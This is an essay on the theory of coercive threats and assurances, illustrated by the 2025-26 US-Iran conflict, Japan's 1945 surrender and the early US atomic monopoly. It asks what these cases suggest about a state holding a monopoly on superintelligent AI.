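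Treisman (2004) objects that standing firm uses up soldiers and money, so a state with several possible enemies may deter the others better by appeasing one of them. The objection applies well to a country like Britain in the 1900s, which had a large empire and several rivals. It applies less to the rival of a state that alone had superintelligence, because that rival would face one overwhelming challenger and have less reason to save its strength for anyone else.

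Sechser's later chapter adds that power tempts challengers to ask for too much. He starts from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other can only accept or refuse. In his version, the target already owns the prize, and a refusal leads to a war that either side might win and that hurts both. If the challenger knew how much the target would give up to avoid war, it would ask for exactly that, and there would be no war. But the challenger has to guess, and the target has good reason to understate that amount.

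Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides and each has an even chance of winning a war. The challenger thinks the target's cost of fighting is equally likely to be 10 or 40. If the cost is 10, war is worth 40 to the target, so it will accept a demand for up to 60. If the cost is 40, war is worth only 10 to the target, so it will accept a demand for up to 90. A demand for 60 therefore always works, while a demand for 90 works half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 50 to the challenger minus its own costs.

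- If war costs the challenger 30, demanding 90 earns it (90 + 20) ÷ 2 = 55 on average. It asks for 60 and gets it.
- If war costs the challenger only 10, demanding 90 earns it (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65 on average. It asks for 90, and half of its threats fail.

The target is the same in both cases. The challenger has become stronger, in that fighting hurts it less, yet its threats now fail more often. It is also better off, with 65 rather than 60. A state whose AI let it fight wars with very little harm to itself might likewise get more of what it wanted overall, but less of it through rivals' obedience.

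Sechser also concludes that threats are more likely to succeed against a target the challenger believes to be determined, because the challenger, fearing resistance, asks for less. By the same reasoning, an AI leader convinced that its rivals were helpless would be the most likely to make a demand they would refuse.

### Why a stronger state's promise is hard to believe

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, agree with Sechser that targets worry about what the strong state will do next, but disagree about why this leads to defiance. Sechser argues that the target resists hoping to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is enough. If the target believes the strong state will come back whether or not it yields, it gains nothing by yielding and may as well hold on to what it has for as long as it can.

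They argue that power makes a threat more believable and an assurance less so, because a state that would win a war is more willing to threaten one again. They leave open whether extra power helps or hurts on balance. Threats work only once power passes some point, and beyond a further point, which nobody can specify in advance, more power may do more harm than good. They think a reputation for restraint, built by keeping deals and not making further demands on those who complied, helps without this drawback. Their example is Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then spent years tying Germany into treaties. That delayed a French and Russian alliance against him, though his successors wasted the benefit.

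They tested the argument in March 2018 with an online survey of 1,028 Americans, chosen to represent the country. Everyone read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it did not. The researchers then varied two facts at random:

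- Either China or the United States had military superiority in the region.
- China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020, and had since either kept to that deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents rated how believable China's threat and promise were, and said how firmly the United States should respond, from accepting the demand to standing firm at any cost. The results matched the theory. When China was stronger, respondents found the threat more believable and the promise less believable. They found the promise more believable when China had kept its word to Vietnam. They were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

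Because the researchers randomly assigned the facts respondents were given, the survey can show cause and effect, which Sechser's historical data cannot. But its subjects were citizens of the world's strongest country answering questions about other countries' islands, not a cabinet deciding whether to disarm. Cebul and colleagues reply that ordinary people think less strategically than leaders do, so an effect found in the public should also appear in leaders. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it is little help in estimating the effect's size when a government's survival is at stake.

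In their history of the subject, they think scholars neglected assurances during the Cold War because mutually assured destruction made them seem obviously believable. A superpower that broke its word risked nuclear war. If that is right, an AI that took away a rival's second strike would also take away the rival's best reason to believe any promise. A state that has only just acquired superintelligence also has no record of how it behaves with that power, so its rivals would have to judge its restraint from how it behaved when it was weaker.

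Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this problem the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Reader Supported News' *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible, His Promises Are Not* quotes him as saying that whatever a coercer does to make its threat more credible also makes its assurance less credible. Warships sent to back up a demand can attack just as easily after the other side agrees to it. A leader who tries to seem capable of anything, as Richard Nixon did with North Vietnam, gives his enemy reason to fear him but not to sign an agreement. Pauly told Trending Globally's *Diplomacy, security, and the "Art of Coercion"* (2025) that the history of coercive diplomacy was "a litany of mostly failures". His cases are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from getting or keeping nuclear weapons.

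Saddam Hussein had little reason to think that cooperating fully with weapons inspectors would save him. During the inspections of the 1990s, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq could carry out 20% of its obligations or 70% and get the same treatment, with no guarantee against another attack. Aziz had an interest in making Iraq look like the injured party, and Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. But Cebul and colleagues also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who pointed out that in 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration would not promise to leave Saddam in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons.

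Libya is a more encouraging case because it shows that coercion can work when the demand is limited and the target gets the promise it needs. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for, and got, assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and in 2003 he agreed to dismantle a nuclear programme that was still in its early stages. But in 2011 the United States and its allies intervened against him during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Although the intervention had nothing to do with the nuclear deal, any other ruler considering a similar bargain can see that the assurances did not protect Gaddafi.

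### Doubting the threat instead

Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, lists several explanations besides assurance that scholars have proposed for why the United States so often fails to coerce weak states. Phil Haun thinks it asks for too much, such as a change of regime or a piece of the target's homeland. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argue that its reluctance to kill civilians lets opponents hamper its operations. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that drones, contractors, a volunteer army and borrowed money have made it so easy for the United States to use force that threatening to do so no longer proves it cares about the outcome.

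Chamberlain's evidence is that American threats worked 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time afterwards. These rates come from only 19 cases, and Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after the heavy bombing of December 1972, but it had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier. If those three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%.

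Sechser also doubts the logic, since a threat that costs little to carry out should be credible. He thinks the problem is that America still needs long, very expensive ground wars to impose its will, and its enemies know it. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, and Gaddafi fought on.

If Sechser is right, superintelligence might remove one of the main reasons weak states have had for defying strong ones. A country that could occupy another with robots, losing few lives and spending little money, would make threats that are much easier to believe than America's have been. In the model, f and p would both go up. But the robots would also make it easier to enforce further demands, so q might go up too. It is very hard to tell from past cases which effect would be larger, because the strong state in those cases always had to worry about its own soldiers.

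### Iran and "unconditional surrender"

The most recent large test of these ideas, involving Iran, began in June 2025 and is still going on. Between 2011 and 2015, international sanctions helped shrink Iran's economy by a fifth. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98% and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief worth nearly $100 billion. The pressure came with a limited demand and a clear reward. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions because he wanted a wider deal that also covered missiles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). So before the 2025 test began, Iran had already made a deal under pressure and then faced a larger demand.

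Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, during direct nuclear talks that Trump had opened with Iran that year. Four days later Trump called on social media for Iran's "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". He added that the United States knew where the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was hiding but did not want him killed "for now" (Madhani and Megerian, 2025, *Trump says the US knows where Iran's Khamenei is hiding*). Khamenei answered the next day that "the Iranian nation is not one to surrender" (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Iran's Leader Stays Defiant as Trump Weighs War Intervention*). On 21 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later without an Iranian surrender. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months. Iran barred the agency's inspectors from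 the bombed sites.

A demand for unconditional surrender gives a state no promise about what will happen to it afterward, which is why Japan's leaders in 1945 held out for one about their emperor. When Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender in June 2025, he said the United States would not kill Khamenei, "at least not for now", which probably did little to reassure him.

Over the following winter the United States gathered its largest force in the Middle East since 2003 and demanded that Iran stop all enrichment. Talks continued, but Iran refused, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

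On 6 March Trump again ruled out any deal short of unconditional surrender, and this time he also wanted the selection of "GREAT & ACCEPTABLE" leaders (The Times of Israel, *Trump: There will be no deal with Iran except unconditional surrender*). Hours later he told Axios (2026) that surrender might mean Iran could no longer fight because it had nobody and nothing left to fight with. That definition describes brute force rather than a demand, since a government can't comply with an order to have no army left.

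The smaller demands had also kept changing. Dartmouth's *Iran and the chimera of capitulation* (2026) lists demands for zero enrichment, low enrichment, shipping out the stockpile and destroying centrifuges, with missiles and allied militias sometimes added. These shifting demands barely met Schelling's condition that the victim must understand what the coercer wants.

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and rejected a 15-point American ceasefire plan. After a truce in April and an American blockade of Iranian ports, the two sides signed a memorandum in June that was far from an Iranian surrender. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The blockade would end, the strait would reopen,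 and negotiators would have 60 days to settle the rest. Fighting resumed in July. The 60 days ran out in August without a deal, and Trump turned to more economic pressure, according to Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026).

Trump's threat at the UN in September to annihilate Iran did not produce a deal either. On 31 October Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal. Both statements appear in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 5 December, nearly eighteen months after the demand for unconditional surrender, Araghchi set Iran's own conditions for talks. He told a conference in Doha that Iran would resume diplomacy if Washington accepted seven demands,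 and that the alternative was another war, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026).

Press TV's *Iran FM* (2026), from Iranian state television, reports foreign minister Araghchi's boast that the enemy went from demanding unconditional surrender to wanting an unconditional ceasefire, and then unconditional negotiations. This is propaganda, and it leaves out the death of Iran's supreme leader, a wrecked economy and at least 1,701 civilian deaths. But he is right that the American demands shrank.

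A lack of assurance may explain some of Iran's defiance, but how much is unclear. Araghchi has repeatedly named lack of trust as a main obstacle because military attacks followed earlier talks, as they did in June 2025 and February 2026. He would probably say so whatever his real reasons were, and there are other good explanations. Walldorf (2026), in *Trump risks falling in to the 'asymmetric resolve' trap in Iran*, thinks the main one is that Iran had more resolve, because its rulers were fighting for their survival and the Americans were not. Iran could also hurt its enemies. Oil rose above $100 a barrel, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in November.

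In the model's terms, Iran's rulers stood to lose almost everything by complying, had little reason to trust a promise, and had some hope of outlasting the attack. All three pushed them towards defiance, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. The case is also a poor match for an AI monopoly in one respect, because a rival that lacked Iran's leverage over the world's oil supply and faced a state that could invade easily would have much less hope of holding out.

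Bombing did not resolve the dispute over Iran's uranium either. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched stock, and asked for access to count it. American and Israeli aircraft had hit the complex, but inspectors still needed Iran's permission to check what was inside.

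## Did the atomic bomb make Japan surrender?

Japan's rulers accepted a demand for unconditional surrender on 14 August 1945, something Iran's rulers refused to do in 2025 and 2026. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had destroyed Hiroshima eight days earlier. This is the only case in which a state used a devastating weapon that nobody else had and its enemy then gave in. Sechser left it out of his dataset of threats because Japan and the United States were already at war.

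If the bomb alone made Japan surrender, a monopoly on superintelligence might make a modern rival submit in about a week. If Japan surrendered mostly for other reasons, its example is much weaker evidence for that. For about twenty years after the war, few historians doubted that the bomb had ended it. Since 1990, several historians who have worked in Japanese and Soviet archives have argued that the Soviet attack on 9 August mattered as much or more. The evidence is a small set of diaries, minutes, cables and memoirs. Japanese officials destroyed many of their wartime papers, and the officials who survived had reasons to shade their accounts.

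### From Potsdam to the emperor's broadcast

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and could not stop American bombers from burning its cities. The six men of the Supreme War Council effectively ruled the country and could act only if they all agreed. They knew they could not win. Wilson (2007) explains in *The Winning Weapon* that the council's members had two plans for getting better terms than simple surrender. One group wanted the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, to mediate. The hard-liners wanted to fight one great battle against an American invasion and kill so many Americans that Washington would compromise.

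On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. It mentioned neither the emperor nor the atomic bomb, which the Americans had tested ten days earlier. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had tried and failed to keep in a sentence assuring the Japanese that the dynasty could continue, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of original documents with commentary. Stalin had not signed, so Tokyo could still hope that he would mediate. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki apparently told reporters that his government would ignore the declaration, while his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, privately called for "careful study".

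The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people at once on 6 August. Japan's army said it could not be sure what the weapon was and sent investigators. Late on 8 August, Tokyo time, Japan's ambassador in Moscow met the Soviet foreign minister, expecting an answer to Japan's request for mediation. The minister handed him a declaration of war. Within hours a Soviet force of 1.5 million men was attacking Japanese-held Manchuria.

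The council met on the morning of 9 August. During the meeting its members learned of a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki, which killed at least 39,000 people immediately. They now agreed to accept the Potsdam terms with conditions, but disagreed about which ones. Togo, with the support of Suzuki and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, wanted only one condition, that the imperial house be preserved. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda, also wanted no occupation, and wanted Japan to disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. The cabinet could not agree either. That night, in the palace bomb shelter, Suzuki asked Emperor Hirohito to decide, and Hirohito chose Togo's single condition.

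Japan's reply of 10 August accepted the Potsdam Declaration provided that it did not prejudice "the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, a 2015 conference paper, points out that this condition went beyond the survival of the throne, because it would have let the emperor veto the occupation's reforms. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, answered that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander, but left the throne's long-term future open. Truman had ordered a halt to the atomic bombings on 10 August, but by the 14th he was considering a third, according to a British embassy telegram posted by the National Security Archive.

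Japan's leaders split again over Byrnes's answer, and on the morning of 14 August Hirohito intervened a second time and told them to accept it. That night a group of army officers seized the palace and searched for the recording of his surrender speech. Anami and the other senior generals would not join them, and the coup collapsed. Anami killed himself, and at noon on 15 August the country heard the recording on the radio.

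### The case for the bomb

Between the morning of 6 August and the early hours of 9 August, Japan's leaders did not know that the Soviet Union was about to attack. The Japanese diplomatic historian Sadao Asada, in a 1998 article, and the American historian Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), therefore put a lot of weight on the leaders' actions during those three days.

On 8 August Togo told the emperor about the American broadcasts describing the bomb. By Togo's account, Hirohito replied that it was becoming "less and less possible to continue the war" and that he wanted it over as soon as possible. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, later recalled that on the 7th Hirohito had said Japan must bow to the inevitable, whatever happened to him personally. On the evening of the 8th, after a physicist reported on Hiroshima, Suzuki told his staff to convene the council the next morning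 to discuss ending the war. When Hirohito explained the surrender to his people in the *Imperial Rescript on the Termination of the War* (1945), he spoke of "a new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

That December, Suzuki told American interrogators that until Hiroshima the council had expected the Americans to invade and had staked everything on beating them at the beaches. After Hiroshima, it believed that they "would no longer attempt to land", because they had no need to. If he was right, the bomb worked by denial as well as by punishment, because it ended Japan's hope of inflicting heavy losses on an invading army. A state whose AI let it win wars without exposing its soldiers would take the same hope from its rivals.

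Frank also offers an explanation for the military's calm initial reaction. Japan had a small bomb project of its own, so its officers understood how hard it was to produce the explosive material. Toyoda thought that the Americans could not have many bombs, or that world opinion might stop them from using more. Nagasaki undermined Toyoda's theory. That afternoon Anami told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and could drop three a day, perhaps on Tokyo next. The number seems to have come from a captured American fighter pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and made it up under interrogation. In fact, the next bomb would not be ready until after 17 August.

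Anami, the minister least inclined to surrender, gave Japan's leaders an enormous overestimate of the American arsenal and still argued for fighting on. If fear of more atomic bombs had been enough to make the army surrender, it should have done so that afternoon.

### The case for the Soviet attack

*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) goes through Asada's and Frank's evidence document by document. Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and had been on the other side of the debate, told Cook in *Why Japan Surrendered* that Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian of Russia, had changed his mind.

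Hasegawa's best documentary evidence is a telegram that Togo, the foreign minister, sent to his ambassador in Moscow on 7 August, straight after the cabinet had discussed Hiroshima, telling him to get the Soviet answer on mediation at once. Togo wanted peace more than most of his colleagues, and he responded to the atomic bomb by trying harder to make the existing plan work. The next day Hirohito told him not to miss the chance of bargaining for better terms. Hasegawa thinks Hirohito meant bargaining through Moscow, because Japan was not then talking to anyone else. He also discounts Kido's story about the emperor on the 7th, because Kido told it under interrogation in 1949, when he was keen to present Hirohito as the man who had saved the nation.

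The army took Soviet neutrality for granted because its whole strategy depended on it. Its planners had moved good divisions out of Manchuria to defend the southern island of Kyushu against the Americans. On 8 August they drafted a paper on what to do if Moscow ordered Japan to leave mainland Asia, and they preferred to obey. The diary of Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, is a rare record of how one hard-liner reacted to the bomb and the Soviet attack. On the 7th he recorded a serious jolt from the bomb and a resolve to fight on. On the 9th he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!", admitted that he had judged wrongly, and proposed martial law and a military dictatorship. He still wanted to fight, but he no longer had a plan for how fighting would help.

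The Soviet attack also gave Japan's leaders a reason to hurry. On 13 August Suzuki refused to delay surrender because he expected the Soviet Union to take Hokkaido, the northern home island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said. Hokkaido had 114,000 troops spread over three widely separated areas, and none were guarding the coast where the Soviets planned to land. Japan's conservatives feared that a communist occupier would abolish the monarchy, so surrender to the Americans began to look to them like the way to save it.

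Frank replies that the first reports from Manchuria listed only three Soviet infantry divisions when there were fifteen, so Tokyo did not know how badly the fighting was going when the emperor made his first decision. Hasegawa answers that this hardly mattered, because the declaration of war by itself had ended all hope of mediation. That seems right about Togo's group but is less convincing about the generals, who had never put all their trust in diplomacy.

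Some of the evidence that the Soviet attack caused the surrender is also weaker than it looks. Wilson and Hasegawa both emphasize that the council did not meet for nearly three days after Hiroshima but met within about six hours of hearing about the Soviet attack. By Hasegawa's own account, though, Suzuki had already ordered a meeting, which was delayed until that morning, the 9th, only because some military members had other commitments. The Soviet attack required a new summons, but the council would probably have met that day anyway.

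The emperor's explanations also point both ways. On 17 August he issued a second rescript, to the soldiers and sailors, that named the Soviet entry into the war and left out the bomb. He was trying to persuade a different audience with each rescript, and officers who had watched sixty cities burn without thinking of surrender were unlikely to be moved by the loss of one more. Some officers, including Kawabe, could not say whether the bomb or the Soviet entry had decided the matter. He told interrogators in 1949 that he felt as if he had taken "a thorough beating in rapid succession".

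### Was Hiroshima just a bigger air raid?

Ward Wilson goes further than Hasegawa, suggesting that the bomb may have had no effect on Japan's decision to surrender. He asks why the destruction of one more city should have made it surrender when the destruction of 66 others that summer had not. A typical raid by 500 bombers dropped four or five kilotons of explosives, compared with about 16 for the Hiroshima bomb. In the three weeks before Hiroshima, American bombers attacked 25 cities and, by his count, did more damage to eight of them than the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, although none lost as many people.

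Japan's leaders paid little attention to the bombing of their cities. Council members mentioned it only twice in the surviving records from May to August. On the night of 9 August, after both atomic bombs had been dropped, Umezu assured the emperor's conference that the army "would never surrender as a result of air raids".

This is very strong evidence against coercion by punishment. Hasegawa adds that Japan's leaders were ready to sacrifice millions more Japanese to preserve the emperor system. If a state with superintelligent AI threatened to black out a rival's cities, the rival's rulers might be just as unmoved.

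But Wilson's comparison of the damage leaves out Suzuki's point about the invasion. One plane had done as much damage as hundreds, so the Americans could in principle repeat the attack every few days and never risk a landing. Wilson also quotes Togo's memoir, in which Togo recalls telling the emperor that the bomb made peace "all the more imperative". The bomb therefore had at least a small effect, since the foreign minister used it to argue for peace.

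Wilson thinks Japanese leaders later exaggerated the bomb's role to save face, and he has good evidence. Kido said military men could bear defeat more easily if they could blame science and not their own mistakes. Hisatsune Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary, called blaming the bomb "a clever pretext". Wilson takes this as a reason to doubt the bomb's importance, but a pretext can matter a great deal to a government that can't agree to stop fighting. The bomb made surrender less shameful, whether or not it changed the generals' calculations. On 12 August Yonai told an aide that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "gifts from the gods", because Japan could now quit the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home.

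### Hunger, blockade and the invasion that might not have come

Political scientists have tended to explain the surrender by Japan's military position rather than by the atomic bombs or the Soviet entry into the war in August. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape argues that the Japanese gave in because they became vulnerable to invasion. The naval blockade cut off the oil and raw materials that their forces needed. The fall of Okinawa in June gave the Americans a base close to Kyushu, and the Soviet victory in Manchuria suggested how the army at home would fare. Pape thinks the atomic bombs and the firebombing, which punished civilians, contributed little to the surrender.

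Frank's figures show that Japan was running short of food under the blockade. The rice harvest fell from about 10 million tons in 1942 to 8.8 million in 1944, and in November 1945 officials expected only 6.4 million for the year ahead. Food imports had almost stopped. On 11 August the Americans ordered their bombers to give priority to the railways, the only remaining way to move food in bulk to the half of the population that lived in western and central Honshu. Millions might have starved if the railways had been wrecked, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that about two days of attacks could have done it.

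Yet the leaders knew that famine was coming. In June an imperial conference received staff papers describing the food crisis and approved the last battle anyway. Hunger probably influenced them by making them afraid of their own people. Frank counts a dozen or so occasions on which senior figures, including Konoe, Kido, Yonai, Umezu and Anami, talked about trouble at home, and Hirohito himself referred to the domestic situation when he announced his decision. They feared a revolution that would sweep away the throne, which they valued much more than the lives of city-dwellers. Civilian suffering can move an indifferent government if it expects the sufferers to revolt, a possibility Pape underrates.

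The American side of the story is awkward for him too. Japan's generals believed they could resist an invasion, and in August 1945 they had some reason to. American planners had expected to face about six Japanese divisions at the start of the planned November landing on Kyushu, rising to ten at most. By early August their codebreakers had found fourteen, along with thousands of aircraft that the Japanese meant to use mostly for suicide attacks. General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might land with no advantage in numbers. In May, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion. The hard-liners' plan was therefore working better than they knew. The Soviet attack from the north, together with the possibility that the Americans would never need to land, ruined it.

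### Several blows at once

The American historian Barton Bernstein thinks it "far more likely than not" that Soviet entry, together with the blockade and conventional bombing, would have brought surrender before the invasion planned for 1 November, even without the atomic bomb. He is more sceptical that Japan would have surrendered by then with neither the atomic bomb nor Soviet entry. The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that it would have, but Bernstein showed that the survey's own interviews do not support this. Asada thinks the war might have gone on past November with Soviet entry but no atomic bomb.

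Hasegawa thinks that with the atomic bombs alone, Japan would have kept waiting for Moscow, perhaps through a third and a fourth bomb. The Americans expected to have seven more by November, and he concedes that he can't say what all seven would have done. The effect of the bomb alone matters most for an AI monopoly, but there is the least evidence about it, because Japan faced only the bomb for less than three days. In that time the bomb made the people who already wanted peace more anxious to get it, but did not lead the government to change its terms.

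The documents do not support the view that the atomic monopoly alone made Japan surrender, but Wilson goes too far in claiming that the bomb had no effect. Frank distinguishes between deciding to surrender and getting the armed forces to obey, and different things may have mattered at each stage. The bomb probably influenced the emperor and the civilians around him more than the army staff, who had a plan that the Soviet attack ruined.

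Historians also disagree about why Truman used the bomb. Gar Alperovitz argues that he wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union, while Bernstein thinks that he mainly wanted to end the war quickly and that any effect on Moscow was a bonus. Settling that dispute would not explain why Japan surrendered. The newly published records in the National Security Archive's *80th Anniversary of the Atomic Bombings* (2025) do not explain it either, because they deal with the weapons' blast and radiation effects.

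### What a beaten country still has to offer

Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that surrender differs from defeat because it "is a political decision, requiring political will". Germany had plainly lost months before it surrendered, but it fought on until Soviet troops had taken Berlin and Hitler was dead. Japan faced the same demand for unconditional surrender, and it surrendered before any enemy troops had landed on its main islands.

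Paul Kecskemeti, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, tried to explain such differences in *Strategic Surrender* (1958), which compares the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. He also asked whether the United States had been wise to insist on unconditional surrender from its enemies. According to Military Wiki, Senator Stuart Symington mistakenly thought that RAND was studying how the United States might surrender, and Congress banned the use of public money for such research.

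He starts by observing that a state can lose a war while it still has large forces. Those forces cannot reverse the result, but the winner would lose lives and time defeating them. By surrendering, the loser avoids a final rout, and the winner gets what it wants "without paying the costs of a last battle". Both sides gain, so they have something to bargain over, even if the winner says it will not bargain. In 1940, for example, France's army had collapsed, but France still had a powerful fleet and an overseas empire that could have kept fighting beside Britain. Hitler let France keep a government and part of its territory partly to prevent that.

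Japan had a great deal to offer in this sense. The American chiefs of staff estimated that four to five million Japanese men were under arms at home, in China and around the Pacific. No Japanese government had ever surrendered to a foreign power, and no Japanese unit had surrendered during the war, so the chiefs worried that the soldiers might ignore an order from Tokyo to surrender and that the Americans would have to defeat them one army at a time. After the emperor's decision, the senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia did announce that they would not comply, and it took several days to persuade them.

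Only the emperor had much chance of making Japan's armies obey an order to surrender, which gave the Americans a practical reason to leave him on the throne. Stimson also wanted a quick end so that the Americans could occupy Japan before the Soviets had a serious claim to a share of it. Keeping a powerless emperor was a small concession for the Americans, but it meant almost everything to the men deciding in Tokyo. The Americans never promised outright to keep him. Suzuki told the cabinet on 13 August that Byrnes's answer offered "a dim hope in the dark", and the emperor accepted the terms because of that hope.

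The term "unconditional surrender" is therefore misleading. Japan gave up its empire, its armed forces and, for nearly seven years, its independence. But its government stayed in place and carried out the occupation's orders, and Hirohito reigned until 1989.

*Concluding a War*, a review of Kecskemeti's book, quotes his conclusion that nuclear powers could either pursue extreme inhumanity or survive by "drastically limiting their expectations of gain" from force. A beaten nuclear state's remaining strength would therefore secure far better terms than Japan's millions of stranded soldiers did.

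### Would a rival facing an AI monopoly be in Japan's position?

Japan submitted after almost four years of war, with its fleet destroyed, its cities burned and famine approaching. It could not strike back at the American mainland except with balloons carrying small bombs. The first superintelligent state would probably issue its ultimatum in peacetime, to a rival whose economy, army and allies were intact. A rival with nuclear weapons could also retaliate, unless the leader's AI had found a way to prevent that. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be closer to Japan's position and may well be easier to compel.

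Japan's leaders could also see what they faced, at least after Nagasaki. The threat of destruction at Potsdam, made before the bomb was used, did not make them surrender. An AI leader that hoped to make rivals submit by announcing its superiority would be repeating an approach that failed in 1945.

Japan's loss of its last outside hope is harder to compare with the AI case. Until 8 August, its leaders expected the neutral Soviet Union to help them get better peace terms. A modern rival might similarly hope to get help from a friendly power, steal the leader's technology or catch up on its own, and it would probably hold out until those hopes failed. When Stalin declared war, he ended Japan's hope of Soviet help and also made surrender to the Americans look better than conquest by the Soviets. A single state with a monopoly on superintelligence could not rely on a worse enemy to make its own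 terms attractive.

Two things that made surrender easier for Japan might also apply to a rival facing decisive AI. Japanese officers found surrender easier to accept when they could say that science had beaten them, and a government that had lost to superintelligence would have an even better excuse. Japan also had an emperor who could order everyone to stop fighting. China and Russia have highly centralised governments, so one person's decision might be enough there too.

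But Hirohito could abandon the generals, their empire and their war and still keep his throne. In Beijing or Moscow, a sweeping demand would remove the person with the authority to surrender. To get a surrender like Japan's, a country with a monopoly on decisive AI would have to demand much less than total control and leave that person something worth surrendering for.

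## What did the United States gain from its atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949?

For four years after Japan surrendered, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had just helped win a world war and kept a large army in central Europe. It first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. These years resemble an AI monopoly more closely than the defeat of Japan does, because the United States faced an undefeated great power in peacetime.

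The United States and the Soviet Union argued about Eastern Europe, Iran, Turkey, Germany and the future of the bomb. American leaders hinted at the bomb in a few of these disputes but never issued an ultimatum backed by it. The period is therefore good evidence of what a monopoly gains just by existing, but much weaker evidence of what an explicit nuclear threat would have achieved.

### London, September 1945

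James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected the bomb to help him at the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, which opened in London on 11 September 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Byrnes and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until the pro-Soviet governments there included more democratic politicians. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, brought up the bomb himself, asking whether Byrnes had one "in his side pocket". Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

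Molotov took his orders by cable from Stalin. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov 1999) reproduces many of these cables. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. On the 27th he predicted that the Americans would offer small concessions to get large ones, and ordered "complete adamancy". He added that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's. The ministers went home in early October without even a final communiqué.

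Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb. The cables he quotes are about Romania, Japan and which countries could take part in the talks, so the connection with the bomb is his inference, though a sensible one. Stalin didn't get what he wanted either. The Allies refused his requests for a trusteeship over part of Libya and a share in running occupied Japan. The bomb may not explain these refusals, since the British, who had no bomb, were the most stubborn about Libya.

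Ordinary bargaining might have achieved more than hints about the bomb. On 28 September Molotov suggested to Stalin making a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. At a meeting in Moscow that December, the two sides settled the Balkan question. Stalin agreed to add a couple of opposition politicians to each government, and the communists stayed in control.

Stimson had wanted the opposite approach. In September he proposed that the United States approach the Soviets directly and offer to stop work on atomic weapons if they did the same, perhaps locking away the existing bombs. He told Truman that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He had seen what Reid Pauly now calls the assurance dilemma. But Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic, and its discussion on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office,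 turned to whether America should share atomic secrets. About 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen polled that month opposed sharing them.

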